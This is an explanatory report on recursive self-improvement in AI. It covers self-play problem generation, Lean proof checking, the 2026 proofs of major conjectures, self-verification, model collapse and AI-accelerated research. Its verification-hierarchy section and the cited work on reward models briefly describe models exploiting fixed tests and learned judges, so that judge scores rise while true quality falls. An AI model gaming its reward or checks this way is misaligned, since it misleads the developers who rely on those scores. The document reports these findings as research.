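Each problem starts from a short program, an input and the output that the program produces. If the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, the input might be 1, 2, 3 and the output 12. The model proposes the program and the input, and running the program in Python gives the true output. The same model then has to recover a missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that gives a stated output, or writing a program that fits several examples.

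The model trains on proposing problems and solving them together. It earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. To score a proposed problem, Zhao and colleagues let the model attempt it several times. The reward for the proposal is 0 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and otherwise 1 minus the success rate, so a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This pushes the model to propose problems that it can only just solve.

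The training raised the average coding test score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 56.6 to 61.6 out of 100. The model's average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training used only code. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which used 57,000 of them.

The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems. AlphaZero began with random parameters, but this model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code, and could write working programs before self-play began. How much a model gained depended on its starting point. Among the coding versions of Qwen2.5, the model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and the one with 14 billion gained about 13. Llama 3.1, from a different family, gained only 3.2 points.

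Running Python code is also a less reliable check than applying the rules of chess. Zhao and colleagues wanted only programs that always give the same output, and they tested for this by running each program twice. A program that chose between two outputs at random would pass half the time.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of one model and no program runner. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The most common answer is treated as correct. A question goes into the Solver's training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that answer, and the Challenger's reward is highest when half of them do.

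Huang and colleagues checked the official answers to 200 questions from each round against GPT-4o's answers, which they treated as correct. Accuracy fell from 79% in the first round to 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The design helps explain the fall, because it rewards questions that split the Solver's votes, and a split vote is poor evidence of the right answer.

R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score dropped to 46.5 in the fourth. The smallest model tested peaked after one round. Before the decline, R-Zero did better on mathematics than Absolute Zero from all four starting models that Huang and colleagues tried. R-Zero practised on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, so this isn't a clean comparison of the two kinds of check, but it does suggest that a model can learn from a flawed check for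 a while.

Several systems from 2026 widen the range of problems models can set themselves. In *MM-Zero* (2026), one model invents a visual idea and a question about it, a second writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the question, so the system practises reasoning about images without photographs. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the proposer-and-solver design to agents that use a search tool, and reports that they match or beat agents trained on human-written questions. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and the solver, but because the judge develops alongside them, it is a less independent check than Python.

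The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, finds that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement have the most reliable checks, with formal verifiers at the top. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) concludes that trustworthy rewards are scarcer than text for AI developers, because a model can generate as many practice problems as needed.

### How proof search works

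A proof checker is about as reliable as the rules of a game. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, a programming language in which a proof is code and every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks the steps for gaps. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

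A model can use Lean much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. It attempts a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and training makes successful approaches more likely next time. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof trained this way on millions of problems that software had translated into Lean, and in 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a "conjecturer" writes an easier problem related to each one the solver has failed, so that the solver can learn from problems it has a better chance of solving.

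Finding a proof is usually far harder than checking one. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible moves at each, there are 10<sup>100</sup> sequences to try, and a computer testing a trillion a second could cover only a negligible fraction of them. The search works only if the model is good at predicting which moves are promising, and language models get much of that ability from training on mathematics written by people.

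Writing proofs in Lean was slow work for people. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem in which software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each took on one small piece of a large plan. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow suspects that the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one, is very large in his field. A model that writes Lean quickly removes most of this delay.

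### The mathematical results of 2026

In 1946 Paul Erdős considered *n* points on a plane and asked how many pairs could be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured a limit on how fast that number can grow with *n*, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

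By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions had been found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. One can verify a counterexample by calculating the determinant and showing that two different inputs give the same output, since no map can undo that. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check is very quick, but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example.

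Results then came faster. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 results at once. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much less of its input a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary computer to answer yes-or-no questions. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson wrote that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

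A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20, by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, using an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood cases, every zero of the zeta function lies on the vertical line where the real part of *s* is ½. For large enough *s*, the function is the sum of 1/*n*<sup>s</sup> over all positive whole numbers *n*. The hypothesis limits how far the primes can deviate from their average spacing.

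In an earlier attempt in August, Anthropic employee Jarred Sumner gave an unreleased version of Claude the same problem and guided its work. Claude failed to solve it, but Anthropic reported that it found a partial result about the zeros. The paper lists Claude as its author. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a proof at the time, but a proof followed about three months later.

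According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), serious work on the successful attempt began on October 6, the breakthrough came on November 15, and by the next day Alpöge and Claude had a proof of a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis on October 6 too, and the timeline in Alpöge's note starts with an OpenAI announcement of that date. OpenAI's result may therefore have helped to start the work that led to Alpöge and Claude's proof six weeks later.

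The finished proof is 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. One independent checker accepted it in about 3 minutes and another in about 28. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the faster checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof. The organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the result within a day.

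This is the best evidence so far for progress by thought alone. The answer followed from the axioms, so finding it required no experiment, but mathematicians had failed to work it out for 167 years. One person working with a machine finished it in six weeks, and the Aaronson–Ambainis run took days. Both times are within the timescale of FOOM.

Neither system started from nothing, however. Claude had read a large part of human mathematics before it began, and Alpöge chose the direction. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes at length a note in which Alpöge describes combining two ideas that he had first seen work together in a simpler setting. The proof builds on Stepanov's argument, which settles a version of the hypothesis for a different kind of number system. That argument relies on counting how many times a function vanishes at a point,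 and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. In place of that count, the proof uses a long chain of theta lifts, an established way of carrying certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude proposed how long the chain should be, and by Alpöge's account it then went far beyond him.

It is still unclear how new the ideas are. In *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof used many things people had already toyed with but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. His first impression was that the November proof works quite differently. In March, Tao had suggested that proving the hypothesis would need either a new kind of mathematics or a new link between existing fields. Going by Alpöge's description, the proof contains at least a new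 link.

Yudkowsky thinks the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of making AI better at making AI. *Understanding AI* considers that a serious possibility, but suggests that the ability behind the proof may instead not extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof is compatible with either view. Yudkowsky's claim covers only what can be tested, and a wedding plan can't be checked against a set of axioms.

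### What a checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it cannot check that this statement is the one people had in mind. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists this as one of three gaps. A file can also assume extra axioms or leave a placeholder for part of the proof. Members of the Lean community raise similar points when they discuss suspect proofs.

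The people who checked the Riemann proof addressed these gaps. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched the theorem in Alpöge's files to the definition of the hypothesis already in Mathlib. A mathematician named Sutherland confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. These checks were easy because other people had already written the definition. A system that invents its own problems has no such definition, and it could prove many theorems that don't state what it meant to prove.

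This problem is larger in software. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input that nobody thought to test. A formal proof about the program would rule out such failures, but only for requirements that somebody has written down exactly.

Automatic checkers also don't show which questions deserve an answer. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to companies using famous ones as benchmarks, because mathematicians value a solution mainly for the understanding it brings. Their complaint applies to the Riemann proof, which came two months later. James Maynard, also a Fields medallist, pointed out that no human yet fully understands it, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge doesn't understand all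 of the proof's arguments.

A self-improvement loop could work without human understanding, so that part of the complaint would not slow it down, but it would still need a way to choose problems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* treats deciding what deserves evaluation as a separate difficulty that better verifiers would not remove. In the Riemann work, Alpöge made that decision, and earlier mathematicians had spent a century and a half establishing that the problem mattered. Absolute Zero chooses its own problems, but by how hard they are for the model, which does not show whether the answers are useful.

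Some searches are also too large even when answers are easy to check, such as factoring a 2048-bit RSA number. In chess, by contrast, checking is hard. AlphaZero can determine who won a game, but there is no known quick way to confirm that an opening move is the best possible. A computer that examined 10<sup>18</sup> positions a second would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> years to go through all 10<sup>47</sup> chess positions. AlphaZero became stronger than any human without solving chess, which is enough for most purposes.

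No one knows whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. This is the P versus NP problem, and Quanta Magazine reported in early December 2026 that it was still unsolved. Most experts think the answer is no, in which case no algorithm could turn every fast method of checking answers into a fast method of finding them.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can check the proof by running the Lean code, but only organisations that can spend on OpenAI's scale could produce results like it.

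It is hard to tell in advance which problems are out of reach. Thirty-five days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Tao thought proving it needed something beyond current AI and suggested 2050 as a date. One week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it around 2035.

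## What happens when a system learns from its own unchecked answers

Programs such as Lean can check a proof, but no program can check a diagnosis, a business plan or a theory of ageing. A system that tries to get better at these by computing alone has to rely on its own judgement. In the simplest version, a model writes several answers to each question and trains on the ones it judges good. If this loop could run without limit, self-improvement would need neither a proof checker nor a laboratory.

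### Why a model's own judgement can help

A model can learn from answers it could already give because judging an answer is sometimes easier than producing one, as with proofs and sudoku grids.

Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are right, and that when it marks them it approves 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it approves 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 57% of the approved answers are right. In general, if the model approves a fraction *a* of its right answers and a fraction *b* of its wrong ones, then

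odds that an approved answer is right = (*a*/*b*) × odds before judging

Training on the approved answers makes the model answer more like its better attempts. If *a* equals *b*, the judging is useless, however strict it is. The data-processing inequality allows the improvement because the model already had the information it used to judge.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement the generation–verification gap. Let J(f) be the average score of model f, and let f[w] stand for the same model's answers after its own judgements have filtered or reweighted them. Then

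gap(f) = J(f[w]) − J(f)

which is 17 percentage points in the example. To measure it, they took 128 answers to each question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had each model mark its own work.

The smallest models gained almost nothing on mathematics problems, although they got some of the answers right. For larger models, Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which compares the improvement with the room left to improve. With some ways of judging answers, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in the model's original training.

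The results also depended on the task. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 solved 9% of 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles, and filtering its solutions raised that to 26%. Versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, even though these puzzles look easy to check. On trivia questions, filtering added less than one percentage point at every model size. A model that has never learned who wrote a book usually can't recognise the right name among its own guesses either.

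Later work complicates the result on trivia. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed as training went on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with old share prices and basketball scores. The two studies' results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* had to spot their own mistakes, which they had found plausible enough to make.

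Davidson and colleagues also replaced some facts with new ones. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but still marked the old answer as correct when shown it. A system that learned from its own marking could keep approving answers it no longer gave.

If the judge stayed equally good from round to round, with *a*/*b* fixed at 2, repeating the loop would take the model in the example from 40% to 57%, 73% and then 84%. But when Song and colleagues repeated the loop on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whether the model had 7 billion parameters or 72 billion. One likely reason is that training removes the mistakes the judge can catch and leaves the ones it can't. The answers also became less varied. Single attempts improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right fell, so the models had lost some of their rarer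 correct answers.

### Asking a model to check its work

A simpler test is to have the model review its answer and try again, without changing its parameters. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this test on the leading models of the time in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They also repeated an earlier procedure in which researchers used the answer key to stop the model from revising once its answer was correct.

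| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds of self-review | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Self-review lowered every score, and the gains reported in earlier research depended on the answer key. The models could not tell which of their answers were wrong, and on the mathematics problems GPT-3.5 changed right answers to wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Some of the gain in the last column requires no insight, because anyone allowed to guess again after each wrong answer will do better on a multiple-choice test.

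Extra computation did help when it was used for voting. GPT-3.5's score on mathematics problems rose from 76.7% to 88.2%, without any outside feedback, when it answered each problem nine times and the most common answer counted. A debate between copies of the model, using the same number of answers, reached only 83.0%. Voting works when right answers agree and mistakes differ, and it stops helping once the model makes the same mistake most of the time.

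These models are long out of date, and the title's "yet" was sensible. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* describes ThinkTwice, a method that trains a model to solve problems and revise its solutions by rewarding correct answers. The survey also cites evidence that unaided review still helps somewhat when the model can compare its answer with an explicit requirement. However, almost all the new systems it covers base their criticism on something outside the model, such as running code or looking up a source, and papers on unaided self-correction have become rare.

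DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, examined how repeated self-review changes a model's text. Three small commercial models revised their answers ten times in each of 144 runs, on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks. In half of the runs, the model received one outside check, such as a calculation, at the third round. In the other half, it had only its previous draft. DeVilling measured how much the wording changed between consecutive drafts, on a scale where 0 means identical text.

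Without a check, the average change fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a drop of 55%. Accuracy on the arithmetic and coding tasks stayed level or fell slightly, so the models were settling on answers without correcting them. The drop in change alone would not show a failure, because a model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it.

After the outside check, the amount of change rose by 28%. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* takes this as evidence that one check restored progress, but DeVilling reports only that there was more rewriting, not that the answers improved. A new fact gives a model something to rewrite. Stalling was also uneven across the unaided runs. By the study's main criterion, only 9 of GPT-4o-mini's 24 had stalled.

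### Rewards for confident mistakes

A mistake in self-review can spoil one answer, but in self-rewarding training it can become permanent, because the model's judgement of its own answers determines how its parameters change. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies the version of this training in which the model's most common answer counts as correct, as in R-Zero.

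Suppose a model answers a question ten times, giving the same wrong answer seven times, the right answer twice, and a different wrong answer once. The majority rule rewards the seven matching answers and withholds the reward from the two right ones, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If the seven had been right, all ten rewards would have been correct. The more often a model gives the same wrong answer, the more consistently this training rewards that answer.

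To separate the causes of failure, Tan and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems with known answers and deliberately introduced errors into its rewards. More errors lowered the final score and, past a certain level, made training collapse. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. When they ran real self-rewarding methods, errors built up during training and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers.

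Their remedy was to train several models side by side and base the rewards on their combined answers. This did 6.2% better than the best single-model method and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. Much of the damage therefore comes from trusting one model's confidence. A group of models can correct mistakes that only some of them make, but not mistakes they all share.

### Model collapse

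A developer could also leave out the judging and train each new model on whatever the previous one wrote. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, claimed to prove that such a process must degenerate. He later revised the paper with two co-authors, and the new version starts from a simpler point. If Q is the old model's distribution of outputs and R the new one's, the new model's average training loss is

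H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of the old model's outputs, which the new model can't change. The second term measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero when they are the same. With unlimited samples, the best possible new model is therefore an exact copy of the old one.

A model trained on a limited sample of its predecessor's output is usually worse than a copy of the predecessor. Suppose one word in every thousand that a model writes is "theodolite", and the next model learns from a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample misses the word is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. If that happens and the new model reproduces the frequencies in its sample, it will never write the word, and neither will later models trained the same way.

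When models train repeatedly on model outputs, they lose rare cases and become less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues made it widely known in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which found that models lose the rare parts of the original data and then degenerate.

Zenil and his co-authors calculate how fast variety is lost in the simple case where each model copies the frequencies in a sample of N items. They measure variety by the chance that two random outputs differ. On average, each round multiplies that chance by (1 − 1/N). With samples of 100, half the variety is gone after 69 rounds, and eventually only one kind of output remains.

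Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse comes from throwing the old data away. If each generation's outputs join the original data instead of replacing them, the damage stays limited. The same simple model shows why. Start with N original items and add N new ones each round, drawn from the whole pool. The new items make up half of the pool after the first round, a third after the second and a quarter after the third, so sampling errors matter less and less. On average, the rounds now multiply the variety by

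(1 − 1/4N), (1 − 1/9N), (1 − 1/16N), …

With N = 100, the total loss is less than 1%, no matter how many rounds follow. Keeping the data prevents the decay but doesn't make the model better than the data.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites later work by Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a tiny share of synthetic data could trigger collapse. Here, "collapse" means that adding more training data stops improving the model, not that the model forgets what it knew. A self-improving system needs to avoid both problems, so keeping the old data would not be enough.

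*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of work up to July 2026, concludes that loops degrade without any outside signal, but that no practical system has to run without one. It also finds that nobody has established how much outside signal is needed to prevent this degradation.

### How much outside correction is enough

Grounding means correcting a learning system with something other than its own outputs, such as data, an experiment or a verifier. In the revised paper, Zenil and his co-authors work out how much a system needs in an idealised case. Let P be the distribution the system should learn, Q<sub>t</sub> the model's distribution in round t, and α<sub>t</sub> the share of that round's training signal that comes from P. The rest comes from the model itself, so

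Q<sub>t+1</sub> = α<sub>t</sub>P + (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)Q<sub>t</sub>

Subtracting P from both sides gives

Q<sub>t+1</sub> − P = (1 − α<sub>t</sub>)(Q<sub>t</sub> − P)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − α<sub>t</sub>, and the fraction of the original error left after n rounds is

β<sub>n</sub> = (1 − α<sub>1</sub>)(1 − α<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − α<sub>n</sub>)

If every share is below one, this product goes to zero exactly when the shares add up to infinity. An infinite sum is enough because 1 − α is never larger than e<sup>−α</sup>, so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the shares, which goes to zero as the sum grows without bound. If the sum is finite, the shares after some round add up to less than a half. The product of the factors 1 − α for those later rounds is at least 1 minus the sum of their shares, so those rounds remove less than half of the error that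 is left.

Take the shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. They shrink towards zero, but their sum is infinite. The product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

After 99 rounds, 1% of the error remains, and it keeps falling towards zero.

If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64. Since 1 − 1/m² = (m − 1)(m + 1)/m², most of the terms cancel when the factors are multiplied, and the product through 1 − 1/m² is (m + 1)/(2m). This approaches one half, so half of the original error is never removed, even though every round includes some outside correction.

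A constant share of 10% would leave 1% of the error after 44 rounds. The outside signal would total 4.4 rounds' worth, compared with about 4.2 for the first schedule. When the shares are small, the total matters much more than how a developer spreads it over the rounds, so a system could get very little outside input for long stretches and still end up accurate.

This result contradicts the original version of the paper, which claimed that collapse was inevitable if the outside share fell towards zero. The revision withdraws that claim, along with the claim that Zenil's preferred method, a search for short programs that could have produced the data, escapes the data-processing inequality. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* still cites the claim about collapse in its original form.

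The model assumes unlimited samples and a learner that can represent any mixture exactly. In practice, limited samples add errors that the outside signal also has to overcome. A proof checker doesn't fit the equation, because it can reject a bad answer without supplying any share of the training data. The target P is fixed. If P is human writing, zero error means writing exactly as people do, so the equation can't describe a system that becomes better than its source. The equation leaves out the time needed to obtain each piece of outside signal, which is the subject of Kelly's argument.

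A loop with outside correction is already in use in customer service. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model that answers customers of a food-delivery business in seven regions. After each round of service, the model trained on its own failures. Its teacher was a copy of the model that had been shown a description of the mistake and a checked repair. Over five rounds, the share of conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, compared with 4.60% for GPT-5.4, the model it was meant to replace.

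The loop depended on a stronger outside model, which inspected the conversations, identified the mistakes and prepared the repairs, and on a person, who approved every release. Accuracy on simulated cases rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, so most of the improvement showed up in the inspections. But customer satisfaction, which doesn't depend on the inspecting model, went from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to 1.7 points above. Jiang and colleagues also needed conversations with real customers to expose the model's mistakes, so the loop could go no faster than those conversations arrived.

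### From proof checkers to a model's own confidence

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* arranges the available checks in a "verification hierarchy", from the most reliable to the least.

| Kind of check | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker, type system | Works only where someone has stated the requirement exactly |
| Running the result | Software tests, compilers, benchmarks | A wrong program can pass, and systems learn to exploit a fixed test |
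| Learned judge | Reward model, another language model | Can't judge reliably beyond its own ability, and training can exploit its errors |
| The model's own signals | Confidence, agreement between its answers | Cheapest to use and easiest to exploit |

The strongest demonstrated self-improvement comes from systems near the top, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better programs by writing many candidates and scoring each automatically. The survey calls this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law.

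The pattern may partly reflect what researchers can demonstrate. Improvement at choosing research topics is harder to prove than improvement at mathematics that a checker can mark, so some progress near the bottom of the table could go unnoticed. Tan and colleagues provide better evidence that the check itself matters, because they changed the rewards while keeping the task the same.

Learned judges are useful up to a point. The survey cites a study in which language models agreed with human judges about 80% of the time, but favoured longer answers and their own writing. It also cites work by Leo Gao and colleagues, which found that as a model is trained harder to score well with a learned judge, the true quality of its answers first rises and then falls, while the judge's scores keep going up.

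A reliable check doesn't guarantee stable improvement either. In one case from the survey, a researcher named Lin used a verifiable reward to train a model to write code. The model's success rate climbed and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero. The training procedure was enough to cause the collapse, without any mistakes in grading the code.

Several research groups are now trying to improve the judge along with the model it judges. One system improves its code and its tests together, using each to find faults in the other. If this works for judgements that no program can check, the lower rows of the table would become much more useful. But the judge might pick up the model's mistakes, and the survey treats the question as open.

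### Can a model imitate a mind beyond its teachers?

Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, which suggests a different limit. Dearnaley (2023), in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, argues that a very large model would become extremely good at imitating people, but that nobody could simply ask it to imitate someone with an IQ of 1,000, because it would have no writing by such a person to learn from. He compares this to geniuses in films, who tend to make the mistakes their writers would make.

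Imitation can still take a model somewhat beyond individual people. Dearnaley expects a large model to write in a single pass text that would take a group of experts many drafts. It might also extrapolate a little beyond the cleverest people in its data, perhaps to an IQ of 240 (a loose figure, since the scale has no clear meaning that high). To go further, he thinks, the model would have to write a new internet's worth of text at its new level and train a successor on it.

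He then estimates how the computation needed would grow, assuming that each generation is k times smarter and needs k times as many parameters. By the usual rule for training language models efficiently, it also needs k times as much text. Each page takes k times as much computation to write, because a larger model writes it, so the total rises by a factor of k². If computers become k times faster in the meantime, each generation still takes k times as long as the one before. With k = 2 and a first round of one month, the next rounds would take two, four and eight months, so self-improvement would slow down instead of accelerating.

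Dearnaley admits that he chose the assumption about computer speed because it gave an interesting result. If smarter systems improved their hardware faster than he assumed, the slowdown could disappear. The argument also assumes that each generation learns mainly by imitation.

Training on verified outcomes removes that assumption. Like AlphaZero, a language model can learn from whatever succeeds, including solutions that no person would write. Dearnaley accepted this in a postscript to his essay, writing that fast and reliable feedback might take AI far beyond human ability in mathematics, some coding and simulated physical tasks. He added that superhuman mathematicians might arrive long before equally capable scientists in fields where checking takes longer.

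The mathematical proofs from 2026 are consistent with the first half of that forecast. On the second half, Dearnaley suspected that quick checks would not cover all the skills needed for FOOM. Some of the text in his imagined new internet would be scientific papers, and someone would first have to run the experiments they describe.

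## AI research: improving software with experiments run on computers

AI researchers have to run experiments too, but theirs take place in a data centre because they study programs. To find out whether a new training method works, they train a network with it and look at the results. They don't have to order materials or wait for cells to grow, which is why people who expect FOOM mostly expect it to start with AI research.

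So far, nobody has been able to skip the experiments by thinking harder. Training adjusts billions of parameters over and over, and the effect of a new method depends on how all these adjustments interact. How long researchers wait for a result depends on how much computation the run needs and how many chips they have. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about

C ≈ 6ND

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of text. A model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. One chip that performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would finish in 50 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens needs 100 million times as many operations, and 100,000 of the same chips would take 35 days. A laboratory can therefore try small experiments all day, but it can repeat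 the largest ones only a few times a year.

### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training. The idea goes through roughly these steps before it improves a product:

| Step | What happens | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | The researcher proposes the rule | Thinking, which an AI can do quickly |
| Code | She writes the program and runs software tests | Mostly writing, which an AI can do quickly |
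| Small trial | She trains small models with and without the rule | Experiment compute, for minutes or days |
| Extrapolation | She fits a curve to the results and predicts the effect at full size | A quick calculation, but a reliable one needs more trials |
| Full training | The company trains a large model with this change and many others | A large share of its chips, for weeks or months |
| Evaluation | Automatic tests score the model, then people use it | Compute for the tests, outside information for the rest |

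Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to train and test trial versions of a model. An AI that thought a thousand times faster than a person would greatly shorten the time spent on ideas and coding. It would shorten training only if it chose better trials or reduced the computing power each one needed. Information from outside matters mostly at the beginning, when somebody decides what the model should be good at, and at the end, when the company learns whether it is useful.

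*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes an accidental test of how scarce compute for experiments is. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted experiments with its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers apparently had more experiments waiting than the available chips could run.

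### How small trials mislead

Researchers often describe the relation between computation and a model's error with a power law:

L(C) = E + A × C<sup>−α</sup>

L is the error, E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and A and α depend on the training method. Researchers can estimate E, A and α from small trials, then use the formula to predict the error of a large model.

Let C be the amount of computation, in multiples of the smallest trial. Suppose the old method has A = 1 and α = 0.10, the new one has A = 0.95 and α = 0.09, and E is the same for both. The new method's removable error is 5% lower in the smallest trial, 3% lower with ten times the computation, and half a percent lower with a hundred times. The two methods' errors are equal at about 170 times, and at 100 million times the new method's removable error is 14% higher. A researcher who ran only the smallest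 trial would adopt the method that is worse at large scale, whereas running all three could show her that the lead was shrinking, if her measurements were accurate enough to detect a difference of half a percent.

Runs that differ only in their random seed also end with slightly different errors. If a team tries 100 worthless ideas, and chance typically moves each result by 1%, the best one will look like an improvement of about 2.5%. An AI that produces ideas with little computation makes this problem worse, unless it also uses more to repeat the promising trials.

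Some methods, such as the self-marking that Song and colleagues tried on mathematics problems, work only in larger models. A team that tested self-marking only on small models would have dropped it.

The best-known mistake of this kind lasted about two years. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used mostly small training runs to work out how to divide additional computation between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that with ten times the computation, a developer should use about 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers used larger runs, adjusted the training schedule to the length of each one, and found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation as their earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. Chinchilla did better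 on nearly every test. In the meantime, several companies had built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

### Faster code for Google's own systems

Making existing code run faster avoids most of these problems, and AI has had some of its clearest successes there. An engineer gives AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a program and a scoring function. Google's Gemini models generate edits to the program, and the system runs and scores each edited version. The models then edit the best-scoring versions again.

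Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Engineers tested the rule on records of past workloads, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain. AlphaEvolve also made one matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The overall saving is so much smaller because the routine accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. But AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so it had slightly sped up the training of its own successors. At 1% a round, doubling the training speed would take about 70 rounds, and the easy savings might run out before that. The scoring was unusually reliable because engineers can check whether a routine returns the right numbers and time it on the chips that will run it.

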